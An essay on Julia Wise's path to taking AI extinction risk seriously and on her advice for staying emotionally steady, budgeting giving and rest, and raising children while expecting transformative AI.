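# Julia Wise on emotional wellbeing while taking AI risk seriously

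## Who Julia Wise is and how she came to take AI risk seriously

Julia Wise is a former social worker who leads the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement with conferences, courses and an online forum. An older staff profile lists her as Community Liaison, while the Centre's *Meet the team* page, from June 2026 or later, lists her as Community Health Lead. People in the movement bring problems to her team, and her profile at the Centre lists mental health among the subjects she has particular experience advising on. She studied sociology at Bryn Mawr College and was president of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, from 2017 to 2020. She and her husband, the software engineer Jeff Kaufman, have given away about half their income or more since 2014. Her blog, Otherwise, covers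 effective altruism, parenting and other subjects.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members use the term "cause prioritization" for choosing which problems deserve money and working time. They supported global health early on. In *Effective altruism in global health*, Celie, Wilkinson and colleagues criticise the movement on several counts but credit its growth with sending hundreds of millions of dollars to altruistic causes.

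AI risk, another of the movement's causes, is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The usual worry is misalignment, meaning that an AI much more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended. People in the community call the worst result "doom", in which AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and "timelines" are estimates of how long it will be until such AI arrives. These estimates are separate from estimates of risk, so one person may expect transformative AI within a few years and think it will go well, while another thinks it is decades away and probably fatal. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the coming years, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the following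 decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI of human-level generality to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Six years of resistance

In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization*, Wise (2022) describes how she came to care about AI risk. She warns at the start that the story is "far from an ideal decision-making process". She posted the piece in May 2022 on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

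Wise came across the idea of AI risk in the summer of 2011, when she was reading a lot of LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to reasoning well. She did not like the idea of directing resources toward AI. Looking back, she thinks her underlying reasons were different from the ones she gave herself at the time. She was already devoted to global health and did not want another cause competing with it. The only concrete thing a person could do seemed to be donating to MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and she did not understand what MIRI was doing or how it would help. The people involved also all seemed to be "California tech guys", which was not her culture.

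In her explicit thoughts, however, she could see how misaligned AI might end everything. But she thought that perhaps this would not be so bad, given how much suffering there is in the world, and she did not know what anyone was going to do about it anyway.

So she had accepted the central premise from the beginning, but doubted how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone could prevent it. Some of her scepticism was reasonable by EA's own standards, since a donor who cannot tell what an organisation does has a decent reason not to fund it. Her unease about Californians was not a reason, and she does not present it as one.

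Wise did not reject LessWrong either. In *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, Wise (2025) recalls finding the site's intensity both off-putting and fascinating. Her training had taught her to think in terms of ethics and emotions, with little statistics or economics, and she says she learned reasoning skills from the site's "picky and disagreeable" members. When something she had written did not feel quite right, she would imagine how a critic from the site would answer it. She went to LessWrong meetups in Boston because they were fun, and hosted EA meetups because she believed the movement was saving lives. She adopted the site's habits of argument, but for six years she did not take up its best-known conclusion, about AI risk.

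Erin Braid, commenting under the 2022 essay, described a similar history but with more anger. Braid had accepted the logic of AI risk around 2012 but resented its prominence, because a movement without it might have won wider acceptance and saved more children from malaria. Braid also remembered feeling pressure to believe in AI risk, because there was so little work to do on AI that professing belief was the only way to signal that one understood. Wise replied that the drive to prove you belong is another of those under-the-surface forces.

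### The friend's worry in 2017

In 2017 a friend and colleague of Wise's, who had worked at an earlier form of MIRI, caught up with old friends and came away especially worried that AI timelines were short. The friend was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit and a member of Giving What We Can, and Wise writes that she felt to her like "My People". The friend's level of concern "clicked" for Wise, who began to feel viscerally that superhuman AI could be very bad for everything she cared about if it came before people were ready.

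She didn't look again at what people could do about AI risk until then. The field had grown by that time to include projects, such as AI policy work, that she found easier to understand than MIRI's research.

She concludes that a person's subculture is weak evidence either way about whether they are right. LessWrong in 2011 was also very keen on cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later), which she thinks deserves far less attention than AI safety. She adds that a homogeneous group loses people who never seriously listen to it. She thinks her past annoyance at "AI people" might have warned her that she was letting group identity decide what she thought.

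Spencer Becker-Kahn read the essay in January 2024, when he was more sceptical of the arguments for AI risk than he had been for a long while. He thought the story taught nearly the opposite of its intended moral, that one should listen to people outside one's own subculture, because Wise began to care only when someone inside hers made her feel that she should. As he saw it, an emotional appeal from an old friend had influenced her more than whatever arguments were available, and she had neither worked through those arguments nor chosen experts to defer to.

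Wise answered the same day, "Yep, that's all true." She wrote that people do decide what to pay attention to and which arguments to dig into on arbitrary and tribal grounds, and that ideally she would have had a better way to choose.

The concession is right, though the objection proves a bit less than it seems to. The friend had worked in the field and had just been talking to people she knew, so her alarm carried some information as well as feeling, even if the essay does not claim that Wise weighed it that way. Wise had already accepted in 2011 that AI might end everything, so the change in 2017 was in how much the thought mattered to her. Becker-Kahn's comment still leaves room for a gap, because Wise describes taking a fresh look at what could be done about AI risk but not reconsidering how likely the catastrophe is. Her change of heart is therefore weak evidence about AI, whatever the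 merits of the arguments themselves, and she does not offer it as more than that.

### What changed in her giving and her work

At first, taking AI risk seriously changed little about what Wise did. She became more willing to donate to AI safety, but many others had had the same idea, and she did not see much obvious work that still lacked money. She kept giving to global health, which she still valued, and to EA community-building. Her job already served all the movement's causes, and she did not think she would be more useful working on AI directly. She did start encouraging other people to consider careers in global catastrophic risks.

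The couple's donation records support her account. In *Donations*, Kaufman lists their joint gifts by date, and none went to an AI organisation before 2023. In 2021, their richest year, they split $400,000 evenly between a fund for global health charities and a fund for EA community projects. The first clear shift towards AI came in 2023, when they gave half of their $74,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places specialists in AI and other new technologies in government roles.

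Even then, Wise did not give AI as the reason for how much they donated. In *Still donating half*, Wise (2024) explains that the couple had planned to donate less after Kaufman took a large pay cut in 2022 to work on detecting new pandemics. Then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had supported many EA projects, collapsed, and the donations they could still afford looked more important. She also kept her own salary below what her employer offered.

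By 2026, AI had become their reason for giving so much. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman (2026) writes that he and Wise drew on savings to give away 81 per cent of their 2025 income because this looked like a critical window for preventing the arrival of very powerful AI from being disastrous. Of the $142,484 they counted, about $10,500 went to the charity evaluator GiveWell for global health, and most of the rest went to groups working on AI policy, AI security or journalism about AI. They also gave to political candidates, in addition to that total.

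Kaufman now argues for spending savings by considering three possible futures. If AI goes very badly, long-term savings will be mostly useless. If it goes very well, the world will be so rich that the couple won't need them. Savings will improve their lives only if AI turns out not to matter much, and he thinks the chance of that is getting small. He adds that nobody should give so much that they would be destitute if the forecast is wrong, and that the couple have a house and retirement savings to fall back on. In 2024 he had put about 10 per cent on AI, war or some other major event making everything weird by 2026. In May 2026 he put roughly 55 per cent on the world having changed substantially by 2028, mainly through AI, including about 10 per cent on futures in which he is not around to write the follow-up. He told readers not to put much weight on the numbers, and Wise has not endorsed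 them.

### Mood and belief

The 2022 essay names two further influences, both about the value of what AI might destroy. One was having children, which gave Wise a gut-level feeling that it was extremely important for them to have long and healthy lives. (She returned to that feeling in a later essay, *Raising children on the eve of AI*.) By contrast, a commenter on *Tentative reasons you might be underrating having kids* found that becoming a parent had not lengthened their time horizon at all, and had made them more open to helping in ways that have immediate effects, such as adopting a child.

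The other influence was depression. Wise had long worried that many people and animals have lives with more bad in them than good, and she noticed that this worry is much stronger when she is doing worse herself. How much AI risk should trouble someone depends on both how likely a catastrophe is and how much would be lost in it. If a large share of existing lives are worse than nothing, extinction looks less terrible, which leads to the thought she had in 2011 that the end of everything might not be so bad. On this account, low mood made AI risk seem less urgent to her, although people usually expect depression to make someone more fearful of catastrophe.

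She later added a note to the essay saying that she does not know whether her impressions are more accurate when she is well or when she is not. Denise Melchin, another commenter, is also more concerned when she is in a bad mood, but she suspected that her good moods were the misleading ones, because when she is happy it takes effort to remember how badly off many people and animals are. She did not want to neglect the worst off merely because her own privileged life let her forget them. Wise agreed that neither conclusion was clearly right, and said she worries that being happy makes it too easy to overlook what things are like for others. She did retract the step from suffering to indifference about extinction, which she called sloppy. The world could well get better than it is now, and unaligned AI could make things worse. The extreme form of that second possibility is called s-risk, the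 risk of a future containing suffering on an enormous scale.

A third reader, commenting on *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization*, reported hardly any link between mood and belief. They had begun to worry about net-negative lives during a very happy period, and since then the worry had barely changed with the quality of their life. It did rise or fall in acute spells, but they could not tell whether this was biased judgement or just a change in how closely they felt other people's suffering. They pointed to psychological research on affective forecasting (how people predict their future feelings) and projection bias (the tendency to assume that one's present state will last), but said they did not know how well those findings had held up when the studies were repeated.

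These few self-reports conflict, but they are enough to cast doubt on advice that treats fear about AI as the distortion and calm as the cure. Someone whose panic has inflated the odds of catastrophe will probably judge better after some rest. Someone in Melchin's position may feel better and lose sight of something real. A person who thinks as Wise did in 2011 might recover from depression and worry about AI more than before, because the future now seems worth having. A person's fear or calm is a poor gauge of the danger. Wise does not propose a remedy, but her observation suggests a modest check, which is answering the same question in a good month and a bad one and being suspicious of any part of the answer that changes.

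### Forecasts since the essay

Expectations have shifted a lot since 2022. Two months after Wise's essay, Lifland (2022) linked to it in *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk* while examining one of his own hesitations about believing in both short timelines and high risk. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones, even if it could have the best humans in the world instead. Before this update, the most bullish of them had given only a 50 per cent chance of reaching that point before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually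 every task before 2028.

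## Her advice on working and resting through a crisis

Someone who believes forecasts like these may well conclude that they should spend every spare hour and dollar on making AI safe, since nothing else will matter if it goes wrong. Wise has argued against this kind of reasoning since at least 2012, mostly in pieces about charity. A commenter under Ozy Brennan's *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, a post about people who expect superintelligence soon and stay calm, mentions that Wise has also written about living in "weird AI times". But the essays of hers that people in the movement recommend to one another are older. The EA Forum's *Classic posts (from the Forum Digest)* includes *Aim high, even if you fall short* and *You have more than one goal, and that's fine*, both about giving and personal ethics, not AI. She wrote her advice on keeping steady through a crisis in the first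 weeks of the Covid pandemic.

### Separate goals, separate budgets

In *You have more than one goal, and that's fine*, from early 2019, Wise describes newcomers at EA events who worry that someone will judge everything they do by its cost-effectiveness. She considers cost-effectiveness analysis a very useful tool and wishes more people and institutions used it, but she thinks it applies to only part of life. She wants to improve the world, enjoy time with her children, be a good spouse and feel connected to her friends and community. These are separate goals, and she has a rough plan for dividing time and money between them. For example, she makes pancakes for her children on Sunday mornings and goes to work on Mondays. She sees no sense in spending time with her children in a way that advances her job.

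Her example about money is a friend's fundraiser for a sick uncle. If Wise donates, she does it to support her friend, and the money comes out of the same budget as coffee with friends. She doesn't have to feel guilty that the money could have done more good elsewhere, because that was never its purpose. She has a separate budget for doing as much good as possible, and there she applies the full analysis, which usually leads her to a cause with no connection to her own life.

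Wise doesn't say in the essay how big each pot should be. When a reader asked, she pointed to a 2012 post on her earlier blog, Giving Gladly. There she advised spending some time noticing other people's circumstances and letting that inform the budget, but not dwelling on it daily, because guilt probably can't motivate a person forever. At the time, she saw donating as basically her only way to have an impact. By 2019 she also warned against giving so much that it closes off other ways of helping, and suggested that around 10 per cent is significant but still compatible with, say, a job at a nonprofit. She sets her own donations once a year, and after that she weighs a holiday, a lunch or a friend's fundraiser only against one another.

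Much of the relief probably comes from making that decision only once a year. Someone who reconsiders it at every purchase has to weigh each coffee against the needs of the whole world. The same method would work for hours. A person could decide how much of the week to spend on AI safety, and then not debate on Sunday whether they should be working.

Wise later said she would change the essay to state more clearly that significant resources should go towards improving the world, because a piece written against extremism might push people who do very little in the wrong direction.

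One commenter thought Wise was really defending having ultimate goals other than the good of everyone, and that she had passed over this dispute. Cost-effectiveness, the commenter argued, is only a method, which people can also apply to their own fitness. The commenter considered hedonistic utilitarianism (roughly, the view that people should produce as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, whoever feels it) the best-supported moral theory, and saw no reason to care more about Wise's family than about anyone else's. The commenter accepted that some activities keep a person healthy, but thought that donating to the local arts group is mostly a custom of the Western middle class and that EA should be bolder in challenging that custom.

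Another reader replied that even if emotional health matters only because healthy people do more good, staying healthy often requires people not to treat their health as a necessary evil. The objector doubted that this was typically true to the degree that Wise and others suggest, and wanted proper psychological research before anyone drew firm conclusions. The objector also pointed out that anxious people write most of the advice about moral anxiety, and that calmer people can decide against buying a mocha without agonizing over it.

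The complaint about the evidence is fair. Wise reports what works for her, and the thread adds a few grateful readers, such as a volunteer who had been thinking of giving up community work for EA causes, though they didn't want to. This doesn't show how common the problem is or how often separate budgets solve it.

In another comment, a reader explains why the budgets may not work. Someone who wants to prevent as much suffering as possible could always help by doing more, so they have to justify every hour spent on anything else. The commenter could resolve this conflict only by counting rest and friendship as self-compassion, which is part of compassion for everyone, and preferred to err on the side of self-compassion. AI risk makes the conflict harder to resolve, because everyone's life is at stake and there may be a deadline. Wise's scheme suits people who accept having several goals,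 but she asserts that these goals are all fine without arguing for it. A strict utilitarian who fears AI can therefore rest with a clear conscience only if the rest improves their later work enough to make up for the lost time, and must keep checking whether it does.

### Keeping the belief and doing part of it

People also fail to do what they sincerely think they should. In *Aim high, even if you fall short*, Wise (2014) imagines believing that a daily run would be good for her health, finding that she doesn't want to run every day, and deciding, to avoid embarrassment, that running isn't healthy after all. Inventing a fact for convenience is silly, but she thinks people do the same with morality. They grant that strangers on the other side of the world seem to matter as much as anyone, notice that believing this would require drastic changes to their lives, and so decide not to believe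 it. When Wise hears the question of whether eating meat is wrong, she immediately turns it into the question of whether she wants to stop.

Her remedy is to let yourself meet a standard partway. She felt she couldn't be vegan because she would miss ice cream, so she spent a summer eating vegan except for ice cream. This felt much less pure than a consistent diet, but she ate far fewer animal products than usual. She adds that being honest about a standard, even if you don't fully meet it, may persuade someone with more willpower. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, has persuaded many people to give to the poor, though he hasn't given away all his own money.

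Together, the two essays give a decent answer to the idea that everything must go to the largest problem. In the 2019 essay, Wise denies that every hour is for that purpose, so a morning of pancakes can't count as a failed attempt to save the world. The 2014 essay is for people who still believe they ought to be doing more. They can admit this and do part of what they think they should, without trying to change the belief. The two essays are slightly in tension, since a person can hardly be both doing fine and falling short by taking the same evening off, and Wise gives no rule for telling which it is.

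The advice about belief applies especially well to AI, because the inconvenient belief is partly factual. A person who can't face leaving a comfortable career has a motive to decide that the risk is small, like the reluctant runner. If they are allowed to believe the risk is large and still do only something modest about it, they have less reason to fool themselves.

Wise has touched on urgency about AI more directly in advice to student organisers. Some members of a student group may think undergraduates should do the normal thing and explore their career options, while others think they should drop out to work urgently on two-person AI safety projects. Wise tells organisers to say openly that the group contains both views. Otherwise, she explained in a follow-up, the normal advice could seem like a front for the more extreme advice. She doesn't tell the students which to follow.

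### Getting less done

*Finding equilibrium in a difficult time* (Wise, 2020) was written for people who were not ill but were struggling with isolation because of Covid. Wise posted it on 18 March 2020, after a week when she got very little work done. She did not expect normal working weeks for a while, and her main advice was that readers shouldn't either, particularly if they suddenly had children at home. She also advised them to look after the basics, which for her were sleep, nourishing food, exercise, sunshine and contact with other people.

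She also passed on the routines of people who had gone into isolation earlier. Kellie Liket, an EA who had quarantined with her family, aimed for six concentrated hours of work on weekdays, kept fixed mealtimes and screen times, and went for a walk and had a coffee before touching her phone. Liket estimated that she had about 60 per cent of her usual energy for work, with the rest going to supporting relatives, playing with children and time lost to anxiety. Emily He, quarantined in Kunming since January, found that half an hour of cardio got her through the day. She also made over a hundred dumplings with her mother.

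Three weeks later Wise reported that she had been too optimistic. She had spent less time than planned watching online concerts and more time working out how to get ice cream, and she told readers there was no shame in falling short of their lockdown ideals.

A reader on the EA Forum later recommended the post to people frightened of AI doom, saying it could apply just as easily to them, but noted that more than 99 per cent of people survived the pandemic. The two situations also differ in other ways. In March 2020, staying at home protected others, and Wise could present sleep and good food as public health measures because they support the immune system. Sleep makes AI safer only by helping people work better the next day. Wise could also tell readers that the problems EAs work on would still be there "when this is over". Fear of AI has no agreed end date, and a person who drops to 60 per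 cent until it is over might stay there for years.

The risk of burnout, the lasting exhaustion and loss of motivation caused by prolonged overwork or strain, also depends on how long the crisis lasts. Overworking for a few weeks before a known deadline may be worthwhile, but doing so for several years probably isn't. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz advises people to stay sane, healthy and solvent in case they later get a chance to help. Shorter timelines weaken this argument somewhat because they leave less time for such a chance to come. But the argument still applies unless the date is certain, and forecasters keep changing theirs. If someone overworks until 2027 and the crisis is still unresolved in 2029, they will be tired when their work may matter most.

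### When to stop reading the news

Wise admitted in the Covid post that she was reading more about the virus than was useful. She applied the idea of diminishing marginal returns, that each extra article adds less than the one before, and suggested readers ask how much and what kind of information will benefit them, and when more of it stops helping much. She quoted Gregory Lewis, a doctor who worked on biological risks at the Future of Humanity Institute. He told his colleagues that the typical person doesn't need up-to-the-minute news, that instant reports take time to settle into a clear picture, and that the media lean towards alarm. People who follow the news constantly therefore get a lot of anxiety and very little they can act on. He offered this as professional judgement and cited no study of news and distress.

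His point about early reports applies well to AI, because outsiders need time to check what a new model can do. The point about alarm applies less well, because AI companies also have products to promote, and a reader can come away with too much hope as easily as too much fear. Wise's own test applies best, and its result depends on the person. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast might reasonably change someone's career plans or savings, but reading it once is enough for that, while someone drafting AI legislation needs to read far more.

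Rafael Ruiz argues for the opposite habit. Because AI may transform the world soon, he recommends urgency, intense focus and taking in a great deal of information, though he accepts that living this way has downsides. His argument is for people who aim to shape the future. It partly agrees with Wise's test, since more of the news is relevant to what those people do. He gives no reason for anyone else to check the news late at night.

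### C. S. Lewis on the atomic bomb

To put the pandemic in perspective, Wise quoted a long passage that the Christian writer C. S. Lewis published in 1948, three years after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It comes from the introduction to his essay "On Living in an Atomic Age", which, as Poss notes in *On living in the age of coronavirus*, goes on to develop a positive vision of how to respond to the threat. The argument of the passage runs roughly as follows:

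1. People exaggerate how new their situation is. Earlier generations lived with plague and Viking raids, and Lewis's readers already lived with cancer, air raids and motor accidents.
2. Everyone was going to die before scientists invented the bomb, and many were going to die unpleasantly.
3. So the bomb adds one more chance of a painful early death to a world in which death was already certain.
4. Dread is therefore ridiculous, and people should pull themselves together.
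5. If the bomb is coming, it should find them working, teaching, bathing the children or playing darts, and not huddled together thinking about bombs.

The third step doesn't account for when people die. Death is certain, but its timing isn't, and most people would mind a great deal about losing forty years of life. Lewis shows that mortality is an old problem, which is some comfort, but he doesn't show that a large rise in the chance of dying young is a small matter.

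The argument is weaker still when applied to extinction. The plagues and raids Lewis lists left survivors who could remember the dead, raise their children and finish their work. He does say that everyone his readers love will die, but each of those deaths would normally leave a world behind. A commenter under Ozy's post felt this difference, because a person who takes comfort in being remembered for their work loses that comfort if AI destroys everything people have made. Lewis's advice on how to spend the time holds up better than his consolation, because huddling is no better a use of one's last years when everyone else is dying too.

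The Gospel Coalition, a Christian organisation, reprinted the passage during the pandemic and based its own call for calm on the belief that "a good King is on the throne". Readers without that faith can take comfort only from the numbered steps.

Wise quoted the ending again in her 2024 essay *Raising children on the eve of AI*, this time about AI. A reader there suspected that many hibakusha, the Japanese survivors of the bombings, would call it badly oversimplified or wrong. The reader had no testimony from survivors to support this, but Lewis does treat the bomb only as a way of dying. He says that bombs may break people's bodies but "need not dominate our minds", which is a lot to ask of someone who lived through one and lost their family. For the same reason, the passage has little to offer someone whose fear about AI is s-risk rather than death.

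Wise wrote in 2024 that she still finds the Lewis quotation useful, but that it doesn't do justice to trying hard to avert futures in which everyone is destroyed. The advice in the last step covers what to do if the bomb is going to fall, but not how to make that less likely. A reader who took it as complete guidance on AI would carry on with ordinary life and leave the outcome to others. The Gospel Coalition similarly warned in 2020 that anyone who used Lewis to argue that Covid shouldn't disrupt life was misapplying him. Wise had already addressed this gap in her Covid post. Right after the quotation, she reminds readers that they do have agency and lists things to do, from explaining the danger to their employers to making protective equipment.

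## Having and raising children when the future may be short

Lewis listed bathing the children among the sensible things he wanted his readers to be doing when the bomb came. He didn't ask whether people under such a threat should have children, or whether they should raise them differently. Wise, who has three, considers both questions in her February 2024 essay, *Raising children on the eve of AI*. She describes living in "some kind of twilight world", where things are about to change and could get a lot darker or a lot brighter.

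Wise used to sort the possibilities into doom and no doom. In the version of *Raising children on the eve of AI* on her own blog, she says the historian Ian Morris helped her move past that by giving her reasons to expect a wild future. An interview with Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, also helped by giving her more specific possibilities. AI might change work and home life as much as the industrial revolution did, leave people without jobs, or stir up political conflict and war. Very capable systems might also behave in ways nobody expected.

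### Training a blacksmith in 1750

When Wise imagines her children's lives, she mostly sees them going to college, getting jobs and doing "normal human stuff, but with better phones". She finds other futures hard to picture. AI might kill or incapacitate a lot of people. There might be more war, more pandemics and general chaos. Or there might be a utopia with plenty for everyone, where people perhaps live as uploads (minds running on computers) without bodies that get sick and die. She also allows for a weird outcome she hasn't thought of.

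Even if change is only about as fast as the industrial revolution, Wise feels a bit like a parent in 1750 who trains a child as a blacksmith or shoemaker shortly before factories take over the work. Most families she knows still count on good marks leading to a good college, then a career and a pleasant life. She thinks this path will very likely change a lot during her children's lifetimes.

She also sees how the comparison counts against her. A parent in 1750 who refused to teach a child smithing would have acted too early, because factories and steam engines took a long time to replace the older trades. Many groups in history have also wrongly believed that the world was about to end or change completely. Wise doesn't want to be "a crackpot" who fails to prepare her children for a fairly normal future because she wrongly expected a strange one. She writes that she may be wrong altogether,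 or only about the timing.

The comparison with an apprentice of 1750 may be too comforting about timing. He could probably have worked at a forge until he died, leaving his grandchildren to deal with the change. Parents now face forecasts, such as the one Lifland and colleagues published in November 2026, in which the change comes before a ten-year-old finishes school. The comparison is more useful for judging which mistake would be worse. A child who trains for a career that never comes has lost some time, but a child who reaches an ordinary adulthood without an education has to live with that for decades.

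Wise adds that in many scenarios nothing parents do to prepare their children will matter much, or the useful preparation is too weird to predict. She therefore plans only for futures in which some skills matter and she can guess which. This is sound reasoning about preparation, since a future in which preparation makes no difference gives her no reason to choose one kind over another. But those futures could still matter when she decides how her children spend their time now.

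### Is it fair to the children?

In the 1980s, the parents of one of Wise's friends asked their priest whether it was all right to have a child given the risk of nuclear war. The priest said yes, which Wise considers fortunate for her friend. She finds the worry unintuitive, but understands it as the idea that it is unfair to people to create them if they will die early, before reaching their potential.

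Wise thinks it is better for someone to have a reasonably happy life and die early than never to be born. She isn't sure about babies, but most children from about age one seem to her to be having a pretty good time. So she thinks even another 5, 10 or 20 years would be very worthwhile for her own children. When she and Kaufman asked, the older ones said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

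This doesn't conflict with the feeling she described in 2022 that it was extremely important for her children to have long and healthy lives, because a short life can be worth having even though losing the rest of it can be terrible.

As evidence that children are happy, Wise mentions the U-shaped curve of happiness over a lifetime, in which people are happiest when young and when old. A reader objected that the curve is questionable, and that in other analyses happiness just falls with age. That would hardly hurt her case, because childhood would still be among the best parts of life, and someone who died early would miss some of the worse ones. The bigger weakness, which Wise concedes, is that there isn't good data on children's happiness, perhaps because it's hard to know how much their answers mean. She is therefore applying a curve about older people to toddlers. Her premise depends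 more on watching children, and most parents would probably agree with her about what they see.

Her comparison with never being born is harder to assess. Some philosophers deny that existing can be better for a person than not existing, since without the life there would be nobody to be worse off. But Wise doesn't need the comparison to argue that having a child is fair to the child. She only needs to show that the child will have no good complaint about being born. Someone who has had ten happy years doesn't seem to have one, though they would have a complaint against whoever ended their life.

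Another reader accepted that a reasonably happy life is worth having even if it is short, but doubted whether parents can safely assume that their child's life will be reasonably happy. Wise's own list of futures supports this doubt, because it includes war, pandemics and general chaos between ordinary life and sudden death. In those futures a child could spend years hungry or afraid before dying, so her argument works best for a catastrophe that arrives quickly.

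Wise says she is assuming the worst case is death, not "some kind of dystopia or torture scenario". She hasn't properly thought through the population ethics of those scenarios (the study of which lives it is good or bad to create). She finds them very difficult to think about, and tells anyone undecided about having children to think about them more.

S-risk could overturn her conclusion even if it is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a child has a 99 per cent chance of a happy life and a 1 per cent chance of a life a hundred times as bad as the happy one is good. A parent who weighs each outcome by its probability would find that the good and the bad roughly cancel out. Some philosophers are stricter, and hold that the prospect of a miserable life is a strong reason not to create someone, while the prospect of a happy life is no reason to do so. On the strictest version of that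 view, no number of happy years can make up for the 1 per cent chance of misery.

But the same reasoning would have counted against having children in almost any century, since some children have always had dreadful lives. Parents who accepted that risk before need a reason to think that AI makes it much larger. Wise doesn't estimate how much larger, so her argument addresses extinction fairly well but doesn't settle whether s-risk, the risk of extreme suffering, is a reason not to have children.

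A reader also objected to the story about the priest, asking whether there would have been a baby boom in the 1990s if priests in the 1980s had said no. Wise's friend would have missed out, but other children would have been born and been just as lucky. This matters for AI because a couple in their twenties can wait a few years, and by then they may know much more about what future to expect. An older couple may not be able to wait, and a younger couple who keep waiting for the forecasts to settle could run out of time too.

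### Children and work on AI

People who think their work could affect how AI turns out face a separate question, which is whether to have children when doing so would take time and attention away from that work. Wise considers two answers valid. A person can decide that they are allowed to make big personal decisions as they like, even if they end up less focused on work. Or they can decide that they care more about the work going as well as possible than about fulfilment in their personal life.

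Wise has heard theories that parenthood makes people more productive or motivated, but she doesn't really believe them, especially for mothers. Still, she thinks it would be "corrosive" for a field to treat not having children as a sign of being a dedicated, high-impact person.

Wise doesn't spell out the damage such a norm would do, but some of it is easy to see. People would give up having children to impress colleagues, whether or not the extra hours did any good. Parents would look less serious than they are, and if she is right about mothers, the norm would hurt women more than men. It would also undermine her first answer, since people aren't really free to make a personal decision if colleagues judge their commitment by it.

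As a compromise, Wise suggests spending a lot of money on childcare, which she says "still seems positive for the kids compared with not existing". Almost any loving arrangement would meet that standard. The comparison is a response to the view that busy people shouldn't have children, but it doesn't help busy parents decide how much time their children need with them.

### Staying in school

Wise's children go to ordinary school. In 2024 she said this was partly because the pandemic had left her thinking that they would not be happier if she and Kaufman pulled them out, even if school clearly became useless.

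An example with invented numbers, which are not Wise's, shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose that a child who leaves school gains one unit of wellbeing if the future is short, but loses ten if the future is normal. If *p* is the chance of a normal future, leaving is better on average only if 1 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 10 × *p*, which means that *p* must be below 1 in 11. A parent would therefore have to be about 91 per cent sure that the future will be short.

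Few people are that sure of extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Even if a parent tripled that figure, keeping the child in school would still be the better choice by a wide margin.

But AI could also leave everyone alive and make school qualifications worthless. The loss from leaving school would then be much less than ten units, so those futures belong with the short ones in the calculation. Someone who expects AI to outdo top experts at nearly everything within a few years might put the chance of a normal career quite low, which would bring them closer to the 1 in 11 threshold.

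Wise thinks her children would be no happier out of school. If she is right, the calculation changes, because leaving would gain them nothing in a short future and lose them ten units in a normal one. Leaving would then never be the better choice, however likely a short future is.

Kaufman's argument for spending the couple's savings has much the same structure as Wise's argument about school, since savings and school both matter most if AI doesn't change much. Wise nonetheless concludes that the children should stay in school. Their conclusions are consistent because the money can do good elsewhere now, but the children have nowhere better to spend the day.

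Wise (2025) defends that last point more fully in *Why we're still doing normal school*, published in June 2025. She calls it "pretty absurd" that schools are essentially preparing children for 2019. In her dream world, her children would have an able tutor, plenty of time outdoors and visits to real places. But her older children usually want to spend their free time with other children, most of whom are at school, or in a programme or camp once school is out. During remote schooling in the pandemic, one of her children had to draw things she loved and drew her classmates as little heads on a screen, which Wise found very sad.

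Home education would also need an adult at home. Wise and Kaufman both value their work, and a good tutor would probably cost much more than any nanny they have had, while public school is free. One of her children dislikes learning activities with Wise much more than similar work from school. Wise finds it curious that people who discuss children's autonomy say so little about who will leave a job to support it. She quotes someone she met at the LessOnline gathering on people who "want to marry a physics PhD" and then keep her at home.

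These reasons depend heavily on her circumstances, as she acknowledges. Her local school suits her children, her eldest was only 11, and she would look harder at alternatives if the school were a bad fit. A child who is miserable at school might gain a lot by leaving, and in that case the forecast does matter to the decision.

### More grasshopper, less ant

Outside school, Wise tries to lean towards "more grasshopper, less ant", after the fable in which the ant stores food for winter while the grasshopper enjoys the summer. The family got kittens, and she tries to make room for more hugs, more things the children find fun, and more travel, even when they miss school for it.

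These choices do little harm if Wise turns out to be wrong about AI. A child who misses a week of school for a trip will still be able to get a job, and the trip is worthwhile even if the child has a long life. Because Wise has mostly chosen pleasures she could justify without a forecast, she can act on her belief about AI with little danger of becoming the crackpot she worries about.

She is less confident about skills. In 2024 she hadn't looked into which careers would be hardest to automate, but guessed that childcare might be among them. A friend told her that children shouldn't build their self-image too much around a career, since careers as people know them may disappear. By 2025 she thought that, in futures that go well, people might still want humans for live music or handmade art, and robots might not yet be good enough for childcare, nursing or plumbing. She also considered that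 survivors of a nuclear war might live as hunter-gatherers, or that not much might change.

Her list of what will keep its value mostly concerns how to live without needing a job. She expects that many people on a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would play a lot of video games, and she wants her children to have other options. She wants to make room for:

- carrying out projects, writing, and making music, art or games
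- friendship, handling conflict and understanding other people's views
- dealing with their own emotions
- telling reliable information from unreliable
- exercise, cooking, building things and gardening

Nearly everything on Wise's list would also be useful to someone with an ordinary job. One parent who read the 2024 essay was preparing for a harsher world, in which human labour loses its value and people can no longer rise by their own effort. This parent planned to teach the children building and repair, and to leave them money and social status. Wise's list would be of little help to a child in that world who has no money. Another reader, a father of four, pointed out that his own job hadn't existed when he was a boy, so nobody could have advised him to train for it.

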